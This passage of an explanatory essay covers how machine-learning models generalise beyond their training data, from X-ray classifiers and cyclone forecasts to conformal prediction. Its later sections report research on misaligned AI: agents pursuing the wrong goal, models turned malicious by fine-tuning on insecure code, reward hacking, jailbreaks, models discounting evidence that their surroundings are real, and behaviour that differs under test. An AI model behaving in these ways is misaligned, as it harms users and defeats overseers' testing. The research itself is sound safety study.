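3. Search for a set of new examples on which the models with higher familiar accuracy do worse.
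4. Check the result with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest sets they found with a clearly reversed relation (a correlation of −0.3 or lower).

| Task | New examples | Largest reversed set |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding on a chest X-ray | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
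| Animals in wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the X-rays, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all the new scans and −0.60 on the selected ones. In the selected wildlife pictures, the bobcats tended to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The bobcat pictures left out looked more like the training pictures, with the animal centred and in daylight.

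A search for reversals will find some by luck, so the controls matter. Random sets of examples kept the strong positive correlation, and the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the selected examples aren't simply difficult or mislabelled. The conclusions also held when the search and the check used models with different types of design, although the strength of the correlation changed. But the check used the same examples as the search. A third hospital can't learn from it how many of its own patients belong to such a group, or how to recognise them.

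The reversal also affects only how the models rank. Every model still did better than chance on the selected set of tumour images. For a buyer, though, the ranking matters more. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second.

### Have image-text models seen it all before?

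Models trained on pictures and captions from the web do well on many test sets on which older classifiers did poorly. When Salaudeen and colleagues tried such models on their selected examples, without training them on the tasks, the reversal disappeared and the lowest correlation was 0.62. They warn against reading this as robustness. The models may not have learned from either hospital, or they may have learned from both, since many of these datasets are public. In either case, the test would not compare familiar data with new data.

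A better test controls what the model learns from. In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP, an image-text model, after removing the web pictures that most resembled the test pictures. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies don't explain its success. In 2024 they separated web pictures by style instead. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, so a large part of CLIP's usual performance depended on having examples of the same style in its training data.

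These results are consistent with each other. A model needs to have seen drawings, but they don't have to include this cow, or perhaps any cow in this pose. Training on the web helped mainly by making drawings familiar.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled the training data of a weather model in a similar way. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and reaches further by taking its own predictions as input. They trained it on different versions of the global weather record from 1979 to 2015:

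- the full record
- a record without strong tropical cyclones (roughly Categories 3 to 5), which meant dropping a quarter of it
- a control of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones
- a record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic, and another without those in the western Pacific

They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, and in all 20 it fell below 970 hectopascals.

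The networks trained on the full record and the control did about equally well, though both somewhat underestimated the storms. The networks trained without strong cyclones barely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, and every forecast from these networks missed it, with nothing in the output to indicate a problem.

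Ordinary tests didn't reveal a problem either. The same networks predicted the storms' paths, weaker cyclones and global weather about as well as the others did, so someone choosing a model by its overall score would have had no reason to avoid them.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics, which often reach equally low pressures. But those storms get their energy differently, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure, so training on them did not help these networks when the relation between pressure and wind was different.

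The networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin. They predicted that every tested storm would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the one trained on the full record. Sun and colleagues found the networks' success surprising because the inputs implicitly show where a storm is. A network trained without strong Atlantic storms could have learned that Atlantic storms never become strong, which fits its training data perfectly.

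So the network can represent a Category 5 storm, and it can apply what it learned about strong storms to a new place. The version that failed lacked examples of strong storms. But a forecaster who understood from weak storms how storms grow would not need those examples, so in that sense the network also lacked structure. Even the network trained on the full record broke a basic physical balance between wind and pressure near the centre of the storm. Like the model that predicted orbits without Newton's law, it forecast well without having the physics right.

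Sun and colleagues tested only one network, partly because it took relatively little computing power to train. They expect the result to apply to other networks, which learn in much the same way, but this remains a conjecture. The more encouraging finding has some support from other weather models. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that these models can forecast extreme rain that is new to one region but common in others. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this for the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024.

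### Better records of rare storms

Newer models have become very good at predicting where cyclones will go. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared them with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, a model called FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went than the physics-based forecasts did. It also located the strongest winds better.

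FGN still underestimated the strength of cyclone winds, and the physics-based forecasts came closer. The training data is a likely cause. FGN learned first from a record that understates cyclone winds and then from a better one, but its storms still resembled those in the first record, and more examples like those would not have corrected the error.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a dedicated database of cyclones. It forecast intensity better than specialised physics-based models did, even though it worked from a coarser picture of the atmosphere. Much of neural networks' apparent weakness on extreme events seems to have come from a lack of good data about them. However, strong storms were rare but present in these newer models' training data, so their success doesn't show how a network would handle events that are missing altogether,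 which is what Sun and colleagues tested.

### Easy questions and famous theorems

Removing a topic from a large language model's training data is hard, but people can test the model with new questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

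The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. They scored 100% when they needed to succeed only once in several tries, so they could answer these questions, but not reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

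These percentages come from easy questions chosen because models had trouble with them. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the failure rate on ordinary questions should be lower. But small error rates compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

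The same generation of models has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 new results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

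Checking explains part of the contrast. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out about five correct proofs from 500 that may all look plausible. With a checker, a computer discards the failures, so a low success rate adds only computing time, and nobody has to follow the argument. Aaronson (2026) remarks in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood any of the October proofs, some of which came with Lean certificates.

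Checking can't fully explain the models' success, because there are far too many possible proofs to find a long one by trial and error. The models must have learned a lot about mathematics that carries over to problems nobody had solved. But a new theorem is in one respect a favourable kind of unfamiliar input, because the rules of logic are certain to be the same as in every proof the model learned from. A checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended.

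For other tasks, a check on the model's output may be unavailable or come too late. A proof checker can't verify a model's count of the mugs that have no steam. Forecasters can compare a cyclone forecast with the actual weather within days, but by then people have already decided whether to evacuate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A warning that an input is unusual would help when nobody can check the model's answer in time. Many detectors of unusual inputs rely on the classifier itself. Some flag an input if the classifier gives no label a high probability, and others if the classifier's internal representation of the input is far from those of the training examples.

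In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no learner can solve this problem without further assumptions. The learner must separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones after training only on the familiar ones. For example, suppose a machine has to reject fruit that isn't papaya, using only softness. Papayas are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of the fruit the machine will meet is something else. That other fruit could be spread evenly from 8 to 10 or from 0 to 2, and the machine's training data would be the same in both cases.

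The best rule for either world rejects everything in the range where the other fruit lies. It is wrong only about the papayas in that range, which are 10% of all the fruit. But the learner gets the same papayas in both worlds, so it can't tell which one it is in, no matter how many it examines. If it rejects both ranges, it is wrong about 20% of the fruit, and every other rule does worse in at least one of the worlds.

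This argument uses the overlap between papayas and other fruit. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible even with no overlap, if the other inputs could be almost anything and the learner's rules are limited. Detection can be learned under stronger conditions, for instance when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the class of rules is rich enough.

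*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a 2025 paper by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, makes a different criticism, that a classifier's confidence doesn't measure whether an input is familiar. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever distinguishes the two. If a picture of an aeroplane contains something that counts strongly towards "dog", the classifier will confidently call it a dog. It will have low confidence about a blurred photo of an ordinary cat if it can't decide between its labels. A detector based on confidence may therefore accept the aeroplane and flag the cat. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't remove this mismatch between confidence and familiarity.

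Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when the training data contains shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with one label. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* tested detectors on inputs that contain the background from the training photos but none of the objects the classifier should recognise, such as a lake without a bird. The more closely the background had matched the label in training, the worse the detectors did, even on inputs with neither the background nor a bird.

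A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors on 56 differently trained image classifiers. Higher accuracy went with better detection up to the accuracy of the standard version, and with very slightly worse detection beyond it.

One of those detectors distinguished familiar photos from unfamiliar ones quite well, with an AUC of about 0.90. But among the familiar photos, its score was no better than chance at identifying which ones the classifier had got wrong. Detecting that a photo comes from a new source is different from detecting that the classifier's answer is wrong, and a hospital mostly needs the latter. A detector that rejected every photo with a yellow corner pixel would identify the source correctly but discard thousands of correct answers.

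### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onwards, gives up on detection and makes a promise about errors. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%:

1. Set aside 99 labelled photos that the classifier has not learned from.
2. Give each photo a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
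3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new photo, return every label that would have a score of 0.8 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

The proof assumes only that the 100 photos are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new photo's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof works for any classifier, although a bad one returns larger sets.

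The guarantee holds only on average over all photos. If 5% of them show snow and the set is wrong for every one of those, the sets can still be right for 90% of photos overall, as long as they are right for about 95% of the rest. The guarantee no longer applies if new photos come from a different source, because they aren't exchangeable with the 99. The method may return only "dog" for the aeroplane. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by reweighting the old examples. This requires knowing or estimating the weights, and reweighting still can't cover a kind of input that never occurs among the old examples.

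### Fewer failures, harder to find

Training on more data has made many unfamiliar inputs familiar, but it helps less with things that are rare on the web. In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues compared 34 image-text models and found that accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training examples of it. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a rare bird adds five points, the next five points require 10,000 pictures, which may not exist.

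As failures become rarer, tests become less likely to reveal them. Suppose a model always fails on a certain kind of input, and 1 in 10,000 of the inputs it receives is of that kind. A random test of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of including none of them, and a test needs about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A service that answers a million questions a day would receive about 100 of them daily.

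People could sometimes guess how older classifiers would fail by looking at their training data. Someone who noticed that all the cows stood on grass might have thought to try a photo of a cow on a beach. Current models are trained on a large part of the web, which nobody can look through this way. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that had already happened, collecting mistakes that users had posted on social media.

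Cyclones are an exception, because forecasters can use physics to work out which storms are possible, including kinds that have not occurred yet. Sun and colleagues suggest using physical models to simulate such storms for training. There is no comparable theory of what people might ask a language model next year.

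## What happens when the thing learned is a goal or a value?

A classifier that mistakes a background for an animal gives a wrong label, and someone else decides what to do with it. Other systems act directly on what they have learned. If such a system has learned the wrong rule, it may stay skilful in unfamiliar conditions and use its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a system can fail. In a capability failure, the system no longer does anything sensible. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it acts competently but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. For example, a delivery robot that falls over in the snow has a capability failure, while one that crosses the snow smoothly but takes every parcel to last month's address has misgeneralised its goal. Goal misgeneralisation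 can do more harm than the accidents an incompetent system causes, because the system still has its skills and uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

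The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, the reward had been correct and the levels had varied a great deal, but the coin's position had never changed. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in just 2% of levels went for the coin much more reliably.

An agent that always moves right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

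This behaviour fits the rule "go to the wall at the end" as well as "go right", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to tell the two apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. So the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

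Three other games gave similar results.

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the upper right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the upper right corner |
| A yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| A reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

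In the game with chests, keys were useful in training only because they opened chests, but the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. In the game with the gem, the training was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal, so the agent made a mistake only if the designers had intended the goal to be the line.

In all these games, identification is the part of the structure assumption that fails, because the training levels didn't distinguish fetching the coin from going right. The other parts hold, since the coin has a location, an agent can learn to fetch it, and fetching it still earns the reward wherever it is.

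One remedy is to let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found that this improved results in CoinRun. But when the agent's internal state was used to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. The internal state seems not to have represented the coin at all, so a coin in a new place would not have registered as unusual.

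### Old names for birds

Language models can extend a rule much further than their trainers expect. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, published by Betley, Cocola and colleagues in December 2025, described a finished model that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on only 208 examples. Each example asked for the name of a bird species, and the correct answer was a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. Afterwards the model behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even when the question had nothing to do with birds. It said that the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

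Betley and colleagues explain this by comparing three rules the model could have followed:

- **Modern:** answer as a modern assistant.
- **Old-fashioned:** answer as someone from the nineteenth century.
- **Old-fashioned about birds:** answer as someone from the nineteenth century when the question is about birds, and as a modern assistant otherwise.

In Bayesian terms, a rule's probability after training is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability it gives to the training data. Suppose a modern assistant would use an archaic name once in 100 answers. The probability of it using 208 in a row would be 10^−416, so the data rule it out. The broad and narrow rules fit the data equally well, however many birds the dataset contains, so if the broad rule was a thousand times more probable before training, it still is afterwards.

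The choice between the narrow and broad rules must therefore come from the model's inductive bias. Betley and colleagues suggest that the original training text contained many nineteenth-century speakers but nobody who spoke that way only when asked about birds. They also cite a study of models trained on bad medical advice, in which rules confined to medicine needed larger weights than broad rules to fit the data equally well. By this reasoning, adding modern answers to other questions to the training data should favour the narrow rule, much as the few randomly placed coins favoured "get the coin". But Betley and colleagues stress that they explained the result after seeing it and have no general theory that would have predicted it.

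### Insecure code and bad advice

The same tendency can spread bad behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an earlier experiment at Truthful AI, a research nonprofit. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nothing in the dataset mentioned the flaws. The fine-tuned model gave clearly malicious answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selection of unrelated questions and 5.9% of a larger set. The original model almost never did. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

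Another group fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the dataset presented insecure code as educational. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the answers imply about the speaker. A teacher may write insecure code to illustrate a danger, but someone who gives it to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious.

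Researchers at OpenAI proposed a similar explanation. They suggest that a model learns many personalities from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens an immoral one. They also found that further fine-tuning can reverse the effect.

Narrow training worsens a model's answers to some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

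These results suggest that language models tend to extend the regularity that their earlier training made easiest to represent, which is often a type of speaker rather than a topic. This fits Ebtekar and colleagues' idea of accessibility, in which a rule takes little to specify if it can refer to something the learner already has. The same tendency could also be useful, by letting a model generalize good conduct widely from a few examples.

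### Do all minds find the same concepts?

Examples of good conduct can spread in the right way only if the model has a suitable concept to attach them to. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who discusses the subject in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), has proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which gives a reason to expect that it will. The hypothesis makes three claims:

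- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. A gear has a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the machine depends on little more than its angle of rotation.
- People's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind.
- Many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will converge on the same summaries.

The hypothesis allows for differences in experience. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they will recognise it as a distinct kind of thing when they first see it.

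Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* argues that AI might come to follow human values without any special method. A system that learns to predict the human world could form a concept of human values, and further training could then tie its behaviour to that concept. Wentworth put the chance of this at about 10%. He is more confident that the things human values are about, such as liberty, are natural abstractions, and has given this a probability of at least 85%. He is less sure that the values themselves are, mainly because they differ between cultures. Two people can share the concept of liberty and disagree about how much of it to give up for safety.

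Critics reply that the concepts every mind needs are probably very basic, such as "discrete object", and that human values are very different from these. There may be several equally good ways to model what people care about, and once a network has found one way to do its task, training puts little pressure on it to find another. The CoinRun agent supports this last point, since a coin is a clear example of a discrete object, yet the agent seems not to have represented it. But that agent learned from a single game. Language models are much more likely to have some concept of human values, because they learn from text in which people constantly discuss right and wrong.

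Emergent misalignment is evidence that models have a concept of bad behavior. A model trained to write insecure code can start giving murderous advice, and to generalize this way it must already group the two together. Quanta Magazine reports that the model trained on insecure code even rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100. It still behaved badly, so having the concept is not enough. Training must also make the model act on it in the right way. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can fit those ratings by predicting what the raters will approve of, including their mistakes.

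As with toxic comments, people may disagree partly because they haven't specified whose values they mean. It should be easier to learn what most people in one town would accept than to learn what is good, but a model that perfectly learned what the town accepts might still reproduce the town's prejudices.

The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose thinks the hypothesis is too unclear for anyone to say what it would mean for it to be true or false. Belrose would rather ask directly how likely AI systems are to generalise in catastrophic ways and, judging by their behaviour so far, sees no reason to expect that they will. The complaint about clarity seems fair, because "natural" needs a definition that doesn't depend on which concepts minds turn out to share. But an argument from past behaviour has to assume which pattern in that behaviour will continue.

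### Safe or "saferous"?

In an appendix, Ebtekar and colleagues apply Goodman's riddle about "grue" to AI safety. They define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding when people use the system. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the training fits both rules equally well. They add that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition. For example, if all the safety training was in English, E could be "the request is in English".

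This argument doesn't show that danger is likely. "Old-fashioned about birds" is also a rule with a condition, and the model in that experiment followed the broader rule without the condition. A condition is more worrying if the model already distinguishes the two situations and has learned to behave differently in them.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives evidence that trained behaviour spreads more widely when the training context is close to the model's usual character. The researchers trained models playing a role, such as "Competitor", and measured how far the trained behaviour stayed confined to that role. For reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, this measure was 34.6 points in the Competitor role. It fell to 2.0 when the researchers had first trained the model to respond in that role as it would by default. The measure fell in all nine conditions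 they tested. This pattern should apply to good behaviour as well as bad.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its models had been told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation, and had tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

### What would show that a value carries over?

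Good behaviour in more situations like those in training is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended value, because the likely substitutes would produce the same behaviour. More informative tests use situations in which the value and a substitute call for different actions. In CoinRun, that means moving the coin. For honesty, one substitute is "say what the rater will approve of", so researchers could ask questions that they know the answer to but that the rater would get wrong because of a common misconception.

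The behaviour should also extend beyond the range of situations in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a CoinRun agent that was trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level and then reached coins anywhere in the level. But how much variety the training needs depends on the task. In the maze with cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

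Correct advance predictions would be stronger evidence than explanations after the fact. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often models show a trained trait inside and outside the area of their training. The two rates lie close to a straight line when plotted on the bell-curve scale used for "accuracy on the line". A line fitted to all models but one predicted the remaining model's rates outside the training area well for flattery (a median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe behaviour (0.67). If the same were true of honesty, developers could estimate how far it would spread. However, a trend in overall rates can hide situations in which the trait disappears, just as average accuracy hid the X-rays on which better models did worse.

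These tests can't rule out every "saferous" rule, because they all share some condition that real use may lack, even if it is only that they are tests. Anthropic says that building tests representative of how a system behaves in use is an open research problem. Researchers can rule out a particular condition by changing it and checking that the behaviour stays the same. They could also try to show that the system can't detect the condition, since its behaviour can't depend on something it can't detect. Showing this will become harder as models get better at noticing differences.
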